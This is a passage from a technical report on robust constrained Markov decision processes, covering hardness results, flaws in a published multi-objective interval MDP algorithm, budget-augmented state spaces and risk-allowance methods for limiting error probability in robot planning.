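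If some assignment satisfies all clauses, a policy that follows it keeps every worst-case cost at 8.18, the limit for all of them. Otherwise, at least one worst-case cost is 8.55 or more. Randomising does not help, because rounding each variable to its more likely value gives an assignment, and the policy incurs at least half the penalty on any clause this assignment does not satisfy. The gap between 8.18 and 8.55 also makes it NP-hard to find a policy close to the optimum.

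Rectangularity does not help because each limit has its own worst model. With 100 clauses, the policy has to work under 100 different models at once, just as it would if the ambiguity set were a list of separate models with no rectangular structure. Kitamura and colleagues use almost the same construction to prove that finding a near-optimal policy for such a list is NP-hard, even with a single cost function. They also refute earlier convergence claims for subgradient descent, a popular method for robust MDPs.

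The proof depends on the policy being stationary. A policy with memory could choose "true" or "false" separately for each clause nature might pick, and so meet every limit even if the formula had no solution.

McMahan's hardness result from the section on known probabilities does concern exactly one cost limit and one error limit, but only for deterministic policies.

| Result | Number of limits | Uncertain probabilities | Policies |
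|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-hard (Hahn and colleagues) | One per target set | No | All |
| NP-hard (Kitamura and colleagues) | One per clause | Yes, rectangular | Stationary |
| NP-hard (McMahan) | Two | No | Deterministic |

Unless P = NP, these proofs rule out an efficient general method that works for any number of limits. None of them shows that the problem is hard with one cost limit, one error limit, an interval ambiguity set and policies that may randomise.

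### An algorithm for the trade-off curve

Hahn and colleagues also propose an algorithm for interval MDPs with several objectives, extending the weighted-sum method of Forejt and colleagues for MDPs with known transition probabilities. Nature may choose new transition probabilities at each step, based on the whole history. An existing alternative translates the interval MDP into a two-player game, which can be exponentially larger.

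The algorithm first expresses the probability of reaching each target set as an expected total reward. For each set, it adds a flag to the state that records whether the run has already visited that set. The first visit gives a reward of 1, and later visits give none. With $n$ target sets, the flags multiply the number of states by up to $2^n$. A planner with one error limit needs only one flag. Because the algorithm maximises rewards, it changes the sign of any quantity with an upper limit. An error therefore gives a reward of $-1$, and the expected total must be at least $-\delta$.

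For one error limit and one cost limit, the main loop works as follows, written in terms of costs:

1. Choose weights $w_R$ and $w_C$ that add up to 1 and for which the limits have a lower weighted sum than every point found so far. In the first round, any weights will do.
2. Find the policy with the lowest worst-case weighted sum, and record its error probability and expected cost as a new point.
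3. If the weighted sum of the new point is higher than that of the limits, answer "no".
4. Otherwise, add the point to the list. If some mixture of the listed points respects both limits, answer "yes". If not, return to step 1.

This procedure is correct when the transition probabilities are known. Step 2 finds the lowest weighted sum that any policy can achieve, so if that sum is above the weighted sum of the limits, no policy can meet both limits. Each round that does not end the search adds a new part of the boundary. The boundary has finitely many corners, so the search ends.

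For an interval MDP, step 2 uses the same robust value iteration as for a single quantity, with $w_C\,c(s,a)$ as the cost of each action and an extra cost of $w_R$ for an error. This gives a deterministic stationary policy and the transition probabilities within the intervals that are worst for it. If some objectives count only the first $k$ steps, the algorithm then works backwards through those steps, and the policy may also depend on the number of steps left.

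To draw the whole curve, the algorithm first puts all the weight on one objective, then all of it on the other, and then tries weights in between until the remaining gaps are smaller than a chosen $\varepsilon$.

#### Mixing the policies

If the limits lie between two points on the curve, the planner picks one of the corresponding policies at random at the start and keeps it for the whole run. Hahn and colleagues show that picking again at every step can give a different result. In their example, always choosing action $a$ earns a reward of 1, and so does always choosing $b$. Choosing between them by coin toss at every step earns only 0.75, because the policy sometimes starts the route for $b$ without finishing it.

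The second case study shows such a mixture. A visitor crosses a museum laid out as a 14 by 14 grid and receives penalties for walking through closed exhibitions. The fastest policy takes 30.97 steps on average, with an expected penalty of 152.06. With a limit of 31 steps, the visitor uses this policy with probability 0.989 and a more careful one otherwise, which lowers the expected penalty to 151.71. With 76.87 steps, the visitor can avoid all penalties.

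### The robot study

In the main case study, a robot crosses an area with obstacles to reach a target while random noise disturbs its movements. Hahn and colleagues divide the area into a grid, which gives an interval MDP with 204 states and 4 actions per state. The probability of reaching a neighbouring cell depends on where the robot is within its current cell, and the intervals cover all these positions. Dynamic nature suits this model because the robot may be at a different point in the cell on its next visit, which can change the probabilities.

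The robot should have a high probability of reaching the target and a short expected distance. A collision ends the run, so a robot that crashes adds no more distance. Hahn and colleagues picked three pairs of bounds from the computed curve and simulated the robot 500 times for each.

| Minimum probability of reaching the target | Maximum expected distance | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
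| 0.95 | 50 | Takes a long route through open space |
| 0.90 | 45 | Randomly chooses between a safe and a risky plan |
| 0.66 | 25 | Tries to pass through a narrow gap |

The simulation results were consistent with all three pairs of bounds, and every experiment took only a few seconds on a laptop. The method therefore produces sensible plans quickly, but the simulations are a weak test of its guarantee. With 500 runs and a success rate of 0.95, the statistical margin is about two percentage points either way. More importantly, the simulated robot followed its own noise model and did not face the worst transition probabilities in the intervals, so a policy can pass this test and still break a limit in another model in the set.

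### Does the algorithm guarantee both limits?

The answer depends on how step 2 computes the new point. The main algorithm requires the worst case of each objective separately. But the value-iteration procedure for this step stores nature's worst response to the weighted sum and evaluates every objective under that one response. Hahn and colleagues treat the two computations as equivalent. In defining the weighted sum, they state that its worst case equals the weighted sum of the separate worst cases, but the one-action example contradicts this.

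Suppose the limits are again 0.15 for the error probability and 2 for the expected cost, and the algorithm starts with weights of 0.95 on error and 0.05 on cost.

| | Error probability | Expected cost | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under nature's worst response to the weighted sum | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.2175 |
| Limits | 0.15 | 2 | 0.2425 |
| Separate worst cases | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.2675 |

The worst case for this weighted sum is $e = 0.15$, where the cost is 1.5. The recorded point satisfies both limits, so the algorithm returns "yes" in the first round. The correct answer is "no", because the only available policy costs 2.5 when $e = 0.05$.

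The result also depends on the initial weights, which the algorithm does not specify. If the weight on error is above $10/11$ (about 0.91), nature chooses $e = 0.15$ and the algorithm wrongly returns "yes". If the weight is lower, nature chooses $e = 0.05$ and the algorithm correctly returns "no", sometimes after a second round.

The procedure for the whole curve fails in a similar way. It records the point (0.15, 1.5) when all the weight is on error and (0.05, 2.5) when all the weight is on cost. It then returns these as the ends of a trade-off curve, although the robot has only one action and nothing to trade off. A planner who read the curve would believe that the robot can keep the error probability down to 0.05 at a cost of 2.5, when the worst-case error probability is actually 0.15.

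#### Using the separate worst cases instead

The planner could follow the main algorithm as written and record each policy's worst-case cost and worst-case error probability separately. Every "yes" answer would then be correct, because in every model a mixture's cost and error probability are at most the weighted averages of its policies' worst cases.

But the algorithm can now return "no" when a solution exists. Suppose the robot gets a second action whose error probability and cost are known to be exactly 0.14 and 1.9, which respects both limits. With the same weights, its weighted sum is 0.228, while the worst-case weighted sum of the first action is 0.2175. Step 2 therefore chooses the first action and records its separate worst cases, an error probability of 0.15 and a cost of 2.5. Their weighted sum is 0.2675, which is above the limits' weighted sum of 0.2425, so step 3 returns "no"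 without checking the second action against the limits.

Different weights would have found the second action, but in other problems no weights are enough. In the example of the crowd and the hall, the algorithm can only mix the policy that always takes the fast exit with the one that always takes the slow exit. No such mixture can guarantee a cost below 14.6 with an error limit of 0.1, while the policy with memory guarantees 9.75. Hahn and colleagues define the problem for policies that may use the whole history, so a complete algorithm would have to find this policy or one as good.

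#### Gaps in the proof

Hahn and colleagues state that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. Their proof relies on the method being correct for known models and shows only how to optimise the weighted sum. It does not show that a good weighted sum keeps each objective within its limit in every model, and this step fails in the example.

The linear program in the proof is also wrong. One of its constraints contains a minimum over nature's choices. The proof replaces this minimum with an equivalent maximum over new variables, but then omits the "max". The solver can therefore choose values for the new variables that make the constraint arbitrarily weak, so it has no effect wherever an interval has positive width. Value iteration does not use this program, so the mistake affects only the argument about computing time.

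Another problem arises when the planner replaces the random draw at the start with a stationary randomised policy, which needs no memory. Hahn and colleagues compute the mixture's expected counts in one model and divide them as in the linear program for known models. They write that the choice of model is not important, but the resulting policy matches the mixture only in the chosen model.

Suppose two doors each lead to the hall with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise straight to the goal. One policy takes the first door and the fast exit, and the other takes the second door and the slow exit. An even mixture of the two has an error probability of at most $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.045$. If the planner computes the counts in a model where the first door leads to the hall with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, then 90% of arrivals in the hall use the fast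 exit, so the stationary policy takes that exit with probability 0.9. In a model where both doors lead to the hall with probability 0.9, the stationary policy has an error probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$.

These counterexamples apply to the algorithm as printed in 2017. The curves in the two case studies may still be correct, because the error matters only where different models are worst for different objectives. The abstract of the journal version, *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019), again includes the PSPACE-hardness result and an algorithm based on value iteration, and does not mention a correction.

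#### What a planner can still certify

The weighted sums are still useful for finding candidate policies. The planner can then use the methods for a single quantity to compute each candidate's worst-case cost and worst-case error probability separately. A candidate is safe to accept if both values are within their limits. A mixture, which draws one candidate at random at the start, is safe to accept if the weighted averages of its candidates' worst-case values are within the limits. If the planner replaces the mixture with a stationary policy, it has to check that policy separately.

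Weighted sums can also prove that no solution exists. If a policy stays within both limits in every model, its weighted sum is at most $w_R\delta + w_C\kappa$. So if the lowest worst-case weighted sum is above this value for some weights, no policy stays within both limits in every model, with or without memory.

The two tests leave some problems undecided. With the single action and limits of 0.15 and 2, equal weights show that no solution exists, because the worst-case weighted sum is 1.275 and the weighted sum of the limits is only 1.075. But in the hall example with limits of 0.1 and 10, a planner would get neither a certificate nor a proof of impossibility, because a solution exists but needs memory. Another way to look for such policies is to add a record of past cost or risk, such as a risk budget, to the state.

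## How can a limit on total cost be built into the states?

A planner can enforce a limit on total cost by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that each state includes both the robot's location and the cost it may still incur. The planner then removes every action that might lead the robot to exceed the budget. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions stays within the limit on every run.

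In the example of the crowd and the hall, such a budget gives the robot the memory that a stationary policy lacks. The robot starts with a risk budget of 0.1, and the right-hand passage uses up all of it, so the robot may take the fast exit only if the crowd pushed it left.

Chen and Blankenship (2004) and Piunovskiy (2006) developed dynamic programming with limits on total cost for known transition probabilities. Dimitrova and colleagues extended it to ambiguity sets. They remove unsafe actions instead of penalising them for exceeding the limit, as Piunovskiy does, because a penalty rules out exceeding the limit only if it is infinite.

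### A limit on every run

Dimitrova and colleagues maximise the worst-case expected reward, subject to a limit $\eta$ on the total cost of every run that can occur in any model. The method works the same way for a planner that minimises expected cost. Costs are undiscounted, because they usually stand for time or energy.

A limit on total cost is much stricter than a limit on expected cost. In one of their examples, two routes lead to the same goal in three steps and earn the same expected reward, and the cost limit is 10.

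| | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three steps | 3, then 1 or 5, then 3 | 3, 3 and 3 |
| Probability that the second step costs 5 | 0.15 to 0.25 | |
| Expected cost | 7.6 to 8 | 9 |
| Highest cost of any run | 11 | 9 |

The first route has the lower expected cost in every model, but the method rejects it because some runs cost 11. Rejecting it is right for a robot whose battery holds 10 units of charge, since the robot would run out of charge on those runs. The method is too strict for a planner who only needs an expected cost of at most 10. If every run costs at most $\kappa$, the expected cost is also at most $\kappa$, but the converse is false.

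Tracking the remaining budget doesn't work when the limit is on expected cost. Suppose this limit is 8, which the first route satisfies in every model. After the steps that cost 3 and 5, the robot has used the whole budget but still has to incur a cost of 3. The average is within the limit only because other runs cost less, and the remaining budget contains no information about those runs. McMahan (2025) makes the general point in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the expected cost depends on all the branches a run might have taken.

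The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, learn from a fixed data set which actions leave enough budget for the lowest possible expected future cost, then maximise reward using only those actions. They note that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces the limit in deterministic models but not in stochastic ones, where they track a different quantity. Other methods, such as Sauté RL, aim to keep every run within the limit. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the state and reshapes the objective so that runs stay within the limit with probability 1.

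### Removing unsafe actions

The method of Dimitrova and colleagues has four steps:

1. Replace each state $s$ with states $(s,h)$, where $h$ is the remaining budget. The run starts in $(s_0,\eta)$.
2. If a transition from $s$ to $s'$ costs $c$, let it lead from $(s,h)$ to $(s',h-c)$ with the same probability as before. If $h-c$ is negative, let it lead to a sink, a special state that the run never leaves.
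3. Start with all states except the sink. Call an action safe if all its possible next states are still in the set. Delete every state that has no safe action, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
4. Remove all unsafe actions and compute the best robust policy with the actions that remain.

Step 3 has to repeat because an action may stay within the budget now and still lead to a state where overspending is unavoidable. On the first route, the robot reaches the junction with a budget of 7. If the next step costs 5, it has 2 left and faces a step that costs 3, so the algorithm deletes this state. Ignoring actions that abandon the goal, the only action available at the junction might lead to the deleted state, so the algorithm deletes the junction too. The first route is then unsafe, which leaves only the second route at the start.

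The algorithm removes exactly the actions that no policy within the limit could use at a given budget. A robot that takes only safe actions always moves to a state that the algorithm has kept, so it never reaches the sink. In a deleted state, every action can lead to the sink or to a state deleted earlier. Following these transitions back through the rounds gives a run that overspends, whatever policy the robot uses.

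A lemma in the paper describes the permitted policies as those that use an action with positive probability if and only if the action is safe. The condition should be "only if", because "if and only if" would require the robot to use every safe action some of the time, which would exclude most of the deterministic policies that the method computes.

### Why the limit holds in every model

Step 3 uses only the graph of possible transitions, because an outcome that exceeds the cost limit makes an action unsafe whether its probability is 0.01 or 0.5. If all models in the ambiguity set have the same support, they share this graph, so the planner needs to find the safe actions only once.

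After the pruning, the total cost stays within its limit whatever the transition probabilities are. Only the expected reward or cost still depends on them, so there is no conflict between two worst cases. Robust dynamic programming can handle a single quantity that depends on uncertain probabilities.

The guarantee fails if the true model contains a transition missing from the graph. A planner who isn't sure whether a transition exists can include it in the graph. The pruning then also covers models with that transition, but it removes some actions that may have been safe.

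Budgets also complicate the reward guarantee. The enlarged model contains one copy of each original state for each budget. Static nature would have to use the same transition probabilities in all copies of a state, so the enlarged ambiguity set is not rectangular even if the original one is. Standard robust dynamic programming ignores this constraint and lets nature choose separately for each copy. The resulting reward guarantee is valid but can be too low, for the same reason as in the earlier example with a fixed number of steps, where nature benefited from changing its choice over time. The limit on total cost is unaffected.

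### How many budgets are there?

If all costs are whole numbers and the limit is 10, there are 11 possible budgets, and a model with 1,000 states grows to 11,000 states plus the sink. If costs have two decimal places, there are 1,001 budgets and about a million states.

Dimitrova and colleagues allow the budget to be any real number between 0 and $\eta$, which would make the state space infinite. In a finite model, only budgets that some run can reach matter. If the smallest positive cost is $c_{\min}$, a run can incur at most $\eta/c_{\min}$ positive costs before it exceeds the limit, so the number of reachable budgets is finite, though it can be very large. For example, if a robot can choose whether to incur a cost of 1, then 2, then 4, and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total, so 15 choices give 32,768 totals.

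McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and known costs, because the knapsack problem is a special case of it. Randomising can help when the limit is on expected cost, but it doesn't help here. If a randomised policy never exceeds the limit, then neither does any action it might draw, so always taking the best of those actions does at least as well. With two separate limits, finding any policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

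The problem is hard because of the precision of the costs. McMahan and Zhu show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the number of digits in the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the model. Otherwise, they round each cost down to a multiple of some unit $\ell$, which may lead to overspending by up to $\ell$ per step. The resulting policy does at least as well as the best policy within the true limit. To rule out overspending, they reduce the initial budget by the largest possible rounding error.

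Reducing the budget even slightly can exclude a whole route. If the best route costs exactly 10, a budget of 9.9 rules it out, and the next best may be far worse. In tests on random knapsack problems, the results with and without overspending were close. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while rounding with up to 10% overspending handled 100 steps in about two seconds. No policy could exceed the budget in this timing test, so it measured only speed. Rounding changes the costs but not the probabilities, so it works the same way for an ambiguity set.

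For some problems, the planner doesn't need to add the remaining budget to the state. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021) call doing so the "naive approach". They study vehicles with a limited tank that they can refill completely at certain states. For each state, their algorithm computes the lowest tank level from which the vehicle can continue safely. The policy then needs only simple rules, such as trying to reach the target if the tank holds at least 10 units and otherwise returning to refill.

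The running time is polynomial in the size of the model's description, to which the capacity contributes only its number of digits. The resulting policy never runs out of the resource and reaches the target with probability 1. Blahoudek and colleagues assume known probabilities, but both properties depend only on which transitions have positive probability. Their method does not minimise expected cost. Its two heuristics shorten the expected time to the target but do not guarantee the shortest time.

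### From total cost to error probability

To limit the error probability, Dimitrova and colleagues treat risk as a cost. They charge each action its worst-case probability of leading directly to an error,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\text{error} \mid s,a),$$

and require the total charge on every run to be at most $\delta$. The robot pays the charge whatever happens next. The planner can then use the four steps above, with $\delta$ as the initial budget.

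The total charge is never too low. For any policy $\pi$ and any model $P$ in the ambiguity set,

$$R(\pi,P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t P(\text{error} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\le\; \sup_{\text{runs}} \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

The sums cover the steps before the run ends. The equality restates the error probability as an expected total, as in the linear program for known probabilities. The first inequality replaces each step's true risk with its worst case, and the second replaces the average over runs with the highest total of any possible run. Both inequalities hold for every model, so the charge is at least the worst-case error probability.

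Dimitrova and colleagues prove the same result for stationary policies by working backwards from the end of the run. At each state, the error probability is the immediate risk plus the average later risk. The charge is the worst-case immediate risk plus the highest later charge, so it is at least as high as the error probability. The argument with expectations also covers policies with memory and runs of unlimited length.

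A planner with both limits can therefore remove all actions that might exceed the risk budget, then minimise the worst-case expected cost. If this cost is at most $\kappa$, the policy satisfies both limits in every model. If it is higher, or if the starting state has no safe action, the result is inconclusive, because the charge may have excluded policies that satisfy both limits.

In the corridor example, the charges are 0.15 for the short corridor and 0.02 for the long one, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the robot must always take the long corridor, at a cost of 10. The robust optimum randomises and costs only 8.15.

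### How far the charge can exceed the true risk

Dimitrova and colleagues give several examples where the charge is too high. In the first, all probabilities are known, and a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The robot has three options at the start, and the limit on the error probability is 0.10.

| Option | Expected reward | Error probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
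| Second | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.9025 | 0.0975 | 0.10 |

The second option has an immediate risk of 0.05. With probability 0.5, it then leads to a state with a further risk of 0.1. The true error probability is $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.10$, which is just within the limit. The charge counts the further risk in full because some runs face it, so it comes to 0.15 and the method rejects the second option. This does no harm here, because the third option is better and has an acceptable charge.

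In another example, the method rejects the best policy. A short route has two risky steps, each with a nominal error probability of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.05 either way. A long route has three steps with a nominal error probability of 0.10 and the same uncertainty. The limit is 0.55.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | $2 \times 0.30 = 0.60$ | $3 \times 0.15 = 0.45$ |
| Worst-case error probability | $1 - 0.70^2 = 0.51$ | $1 - 0.85^3 = 0.386$ |
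| Worst-case discounted reward | 1.96 | 1.23 |

Both routes stay within the limit. The short route yields a higher discounted reward because the reward arrives earlier, but its charge is 0.60, so the method chooses the long route.

The charge is too high for the short route because the robot faces the second risk only if it survives the first. A planner could correct this by tracking the probability of survival. The budget state would record the product of the factors $1-\hat r(s,a)$ so far, and the planner would keep this product at $1-\delta$ or above on every run. The bound remains valid because the probability of surviving from any state is at least $1-\hat r(s,a)$ times the lowest probability of surviving from a possible next state. For the short route, the bound is exactly 0.51. For the second option in the previous example, it falls only from 0.15 to 0.145, because the excess there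 comes from counting a risk that only half the runs face.

#### Loops

If a risky action can repeat, the total charge in a run can exceed the error probability by any amount. In the third example, the robot goes to a safe state with probability 0.9 and to a trap with probability 0.1. At each step in the trap, it has an error with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays there. The error probability is 0.1, because the robot eventually has an error if it enters the trap and never has one otherwise. But each step in the trap adds 0.1 to the charge, and a run can stay there for any number of steps, so the charge has no upper limit.

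Dimitrova and colleagues fix this by adding to the error states every state from which an error is certain under all policies. The planner can find these states from the graph. The trap then counts as an error state, and the only error probability counted is 0.1, for the step that may lead into it.

The repair doesn't help if the robot may still escape. At the jamming door with known probabilities, a robot that keeps pushing has an error probability of 0.04. Because an error is not certain, the door does not become an error state. But each push adds 0.01 to the charge, and any number of pushes may fail, so the charge has no upper limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, the robot may push five times and must then give up. If it can't give up safely, the method finds no policy, although pushing until the door opens would keep the error probability within the limit.

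Each push leaves the door shut with probability 0.75, so a robot that can give up safely after five failed pushes does so in $0.75^5$, or 24%, of runs. It gives up this often even though its error probability is about 0.031, which leaves almost two fifths of the permitted risk unused.

For a stationary deterministic policy, the charge is finite only if no run repeats a risky action. Dimitrova and colleagues use this to show that a finite charge is at most the sum of the worst-case probabilities of all transitions into error states that the policy might use. If this sum is small, the charge cannot be far above the true error probability. In a large model, the sum may be well above 1 even if each risk is small.

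### The connection with sums of step risks

Dimitrova and colleagues write that, when the probabilities are known, their approximation "precisely coincides" with one in an earlier paper on space exploration, but the two approximations are related rather than identical.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, limit the probability that a vehicle ever leaves a permitted region within $N$ steps. They use Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

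$$\Pr[\text{outside at some step}] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Pr[\text{outside at step } k].$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of steps outside the region. It is too high if a vehicle can be outside at several steps, since each of them counts. But it weights every step by its probability, so it is an average over runs, whereas the charge of Dimitrova and colleagues is the highest total of any run.

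The second option of the first example shows the difference. An error occurs with probability 0.05 at the first step and 0.05 at the second. If the run ends after an error, these events cannot both happen, so their probabilities sum to exactly the true error probability, 0.10. The charge is 0.15. When an error ends the run, the sum of step risks therefore gives the same linear constraint as in the program for known probabilities, and the constraint is exact.

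In tests by Ono and colleagues, Boole's inequality was only slightly conservative. For a path-planning problem with a 10% limit on the probability of failure, the computed bound was 8.70%, and 8.05% of simulated runs failed. With a 1% limit, the bound was 0.95%, and 0.81% of runs failed.

The loss can be much larger when the permitted failure probability is high and vehicles stay outside the region for several steps. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues tested the approximation on a vehicle whose lowest-cost positions are unsafe in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023). With a required safety probability of 0.6, the approximate method's policy had a cost of 5,822, compared with 4,122 for the exact optimum. Their exact method adds one bit to the state to record whether the run has been safe so far, and penalises only the first violation.

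A disturbing side effect of the exact solution is that after a violation, the policy ignores safety and only minimises cost, because the run has already failed. In a fishery example, it catches all the remaining fish once the stock has fallen below the required level. This can happen only if the system continues to operate after an error. In a model where error states are never left and no action there matters, the extra bit that records whether an error has occurred is unnecessary, because the state already shows it.

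### Memory and randomisation

The abstract of the 2016 paper states that the best policy under a limit on error probability requires memory and randomisation, but the paper's examples show only that it requires randomisation.

With a limit of 0.05 in the first example, the only acceptable deterministic policy is the first option, which earns 0.3. If the robot tosses a coin between the first and third options, its error probability is 0.04875 and its expected reward is 0.60125. The method still rejects this policy because the limit applies to every run, and a run that takes the third option has a charge of 0.10, even though the robot takes that option only half the time.

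None of the paper's examples shows that memory is useful, but the claim is correct for ambiguity sets, as the example of the crowd and the hall shows.

Avoiding randomisation also lengthened the average drive in an example by Ono and colleagues. They planned a Mars landing followed by a drive to scientific targets, using real terrain data with four million possible positions. When they lowered the limit on the failure probability from 1% to 0.1%, the best landing site moved to a safer area, the computed risk fell to 0.016%, and the expected driving distance rose from 637.81 to 644.82 metres. Choosing randomly between the two landing plans would have shortened the average drive by using more of the permitted risk.

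In the budget method, a planner can draw the initial budget at random. For each draw, the error probability is at most the budget drawn, so the overall error probability is at most $\delta$ if the average budget is at most $\delta$. In the first example, the robot can start with a budget of 0.10 or 0, each with probability 0.5, which gives the coin-toss policy. In the corridor example, it can start with a budget of 0.15 with probability 0.231 and a budget of 0.02 otherwise. The average is 0.05, and the expected cost falls from 10 to 8.15, the robust optimum. A random initial budget doesn't help at the jamming door, where the charge is too high because it ignores how unlikely a long series of failed pushes is.

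## Can a limit on error probability be tracked without the loss?

The budget method rejects some acceptable policies, such as pushing at the jamming door until it opens, because it counts risks in full against each run even though most runs never face them. A planner can avoid this loss by giving each possible next state its own share of the permitted risk and limiting only the average of these shares.

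### One allowance for each next state

Let $b$ be the robot's current risk allowance, which starts at $\delta$. In state $s$, the policy chooses an action $a$ and an allowance $v(s')$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next state, such that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \le b .$$

An error state must get an allowance of 1. After each transition, the robot continues with the allowance of the state it reached. If the policy chooses at random, the left-hand side only has to be at most $b$ on average over the draws.

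At the jamming door, an allowance of 0.04 is enough. The stairs get 1, the goal gets 0 and the shut door gets 0.04, so the average is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.04$. After a failed push, the robot still has an allowance of 0.04, so it can keep pushing until the run ends. If it starts with 0.05, its allowance grows to 0.053 after one failed push and 0.058 after two, because the average included the risk of reaching the stairs, which didn't happen.

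The rule also gives the correct value in the example by Dimitrova and colleagues, where the total charge was 0.15 but the true error probability was 0.10. The second option has a 0.05 probability of leading to an error, a 0.5 probability of leading to a state with a further risk of 0.10, and a 0.45 probability of a safe outcome. These outcomes need allowances of 1, 0.10 and 0, so the average is $0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.45 \times 0 = 0.10$, and the option is acceptable under a limit of 0.10.

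The proof that the rule keeps the error probability within the initial allowance is by induction. Let $R_k(s,b)$ be the probability of an error within $k$ steps, starting in state $s$ with allowance $b$. The claim is that $R_k(s,b) \le b$ for every $k$. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in an error state, where the allowance is also 1, and 0 everywhere else. If the claim holds for $k-1$ steps, then

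$$R_k(s,b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_{k-1}(s',v(s')) \le \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \le b .$$

If the choice is random, the same inequalities hold after averaging over the draws. As $k$ grows, $R_k$ rises towards the error probability of the whole run, so that probability can't exceed $b$ either.

The rule also allows every policy with an error probability of at most $\delta$. For any such policy, the planner can set each allowance to the policy's actual error probability from the next state onwards. The average allowance then equals the policy's error probability from the current state, so the policy obeys the rule.

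### Uncertain probabilities and expected cost

With an ambiguity set, the average has to stay within the allowance for nature's worst choice:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \le b .$$

The induction still works because the inequality holds for whatever distribution nature picks, even if nature picks a new one at every step. If the set is rectangular, dynamic nature can make the worst choice after every history, so the rule still excludes no acceptable policy. Without rectangularity, the rule remains safe but may exclude acceptable policies.

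In the other example by Dimitrova and colleagues, the short route has two steps, each with a worst-case risk of 0.30. It needs an allowance of $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.51$, so it is within the limit of 0.55, although its charge was 0.60.

The planner can now minimise expected cost over the enlarged states $(s,b)$. Let $V(s,b)$ be the lowest worst-case expected cost from $s$ with allowance $b$, and let $\rho$ be a random choice of an action and allowances that obeys the rule. Then

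$$V(s,b) = \min_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\Big[c(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s',v(s'))\Big].$$

This maximum is separate from the one in the risk rule, so the worst model for cost may differ from the worst model for risk. If every run ends and the expected costs are finite, $V(s_0,\delta)$ is the lowest cost the planner can guarantee against dynamic nature. Computing it for every $\delta$ gives the robust trade-off curve.

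In the example of the crowd and the hall, weighted sums were not enough to determine whether a policy can meet limits of 0.1 on error probability and 10 on cost. Using allowances shows that one can. If the robot assigns an allowance of 0.1 to each passage, the average is 0.1 whatever the crowd does. Solving the equation then gives the policy with memory from that example, which has a guaranteed cost of 9.75.

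*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents the robust rule for rectangular sets. It proves that every policy obeying the rule respects the limit in every model, and that the best such policy comes close to any other safe policy in expected reward. The paper leaves the reward to a learning algorithm, so this report derives the equation for $V$ by combining the rule with the robust Bellman equation. The derivation relies on the argument above that the rule excludes no acceptable policy and that the worst-case cost in a rectangular set can be computed state by state.

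### The price of tracking allowances

The planner needs the least achievable risk in each state. Suppose pushing is the robot's only option at the door, and the planner gives the shut door an allowance of 0.039, slightly below the least achievable risk of 0.04. The allowance then shrinks with every failed push. After the twelfth, it is 0.008, less than the immediate risk of the next push, so the robot has no permitted action left.

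To prevent this, the planner computes a number $\beta(s)$ for each state, equal to 1 in error states, such that some action satisfies

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\beta(s') \le \beta(s),$$

and never assigns a state less than its $\beta(s)$. The robot can then always take this action and give each next state its own $\beta(s')$. (This $\beta(s)$ has nothing to do with the confidence failure rate $\beta$.) The upper sequence of interval iteration is safe to use for this purpose.

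A bound that is too high wastes some of the permitted risk. Let $d$ be the largest amount by which any $\beta(s)$ exceeds the least achievable risk, and let $B$ be the largest total reward, in absolute value, that any run can have. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that the loss in expected reward is at most $2B\varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d}{d + \delta - \beta(s_0)} .$$

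With $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta(s_0) = 0.01$ and $d = 0.001$, the loss is at most about 5% of $B$. The theorem requires $\beta(s_0)$ to be strictly below $\delta$. For undiscounted totals, it also requires a finite $B$, though the safety guarantee does not. The jamming door has no finite $B$ because a run can include any number of pushes.

The allowance can take any value between $\beta(s)$ and 1, so the enlarged model has infinitely many states. Restricting the allowance to a grid makes the model finite, and with 101 grid values, a model with 1,000 states grows to about 101,000. Rounding at random can preserve the limit. If a state should get an allowance of 0.034 and the nearest grid values are 0.03 and 0.04, the robot can draw 0.03 with probability 0.6 and 0.04 with probability 0.4 on arrival. The average is still 0.034, so the induction still holds. If the grid includes $\beta(s)$ for each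 state, the error probability stays within the limit, though the computed cost can rise.

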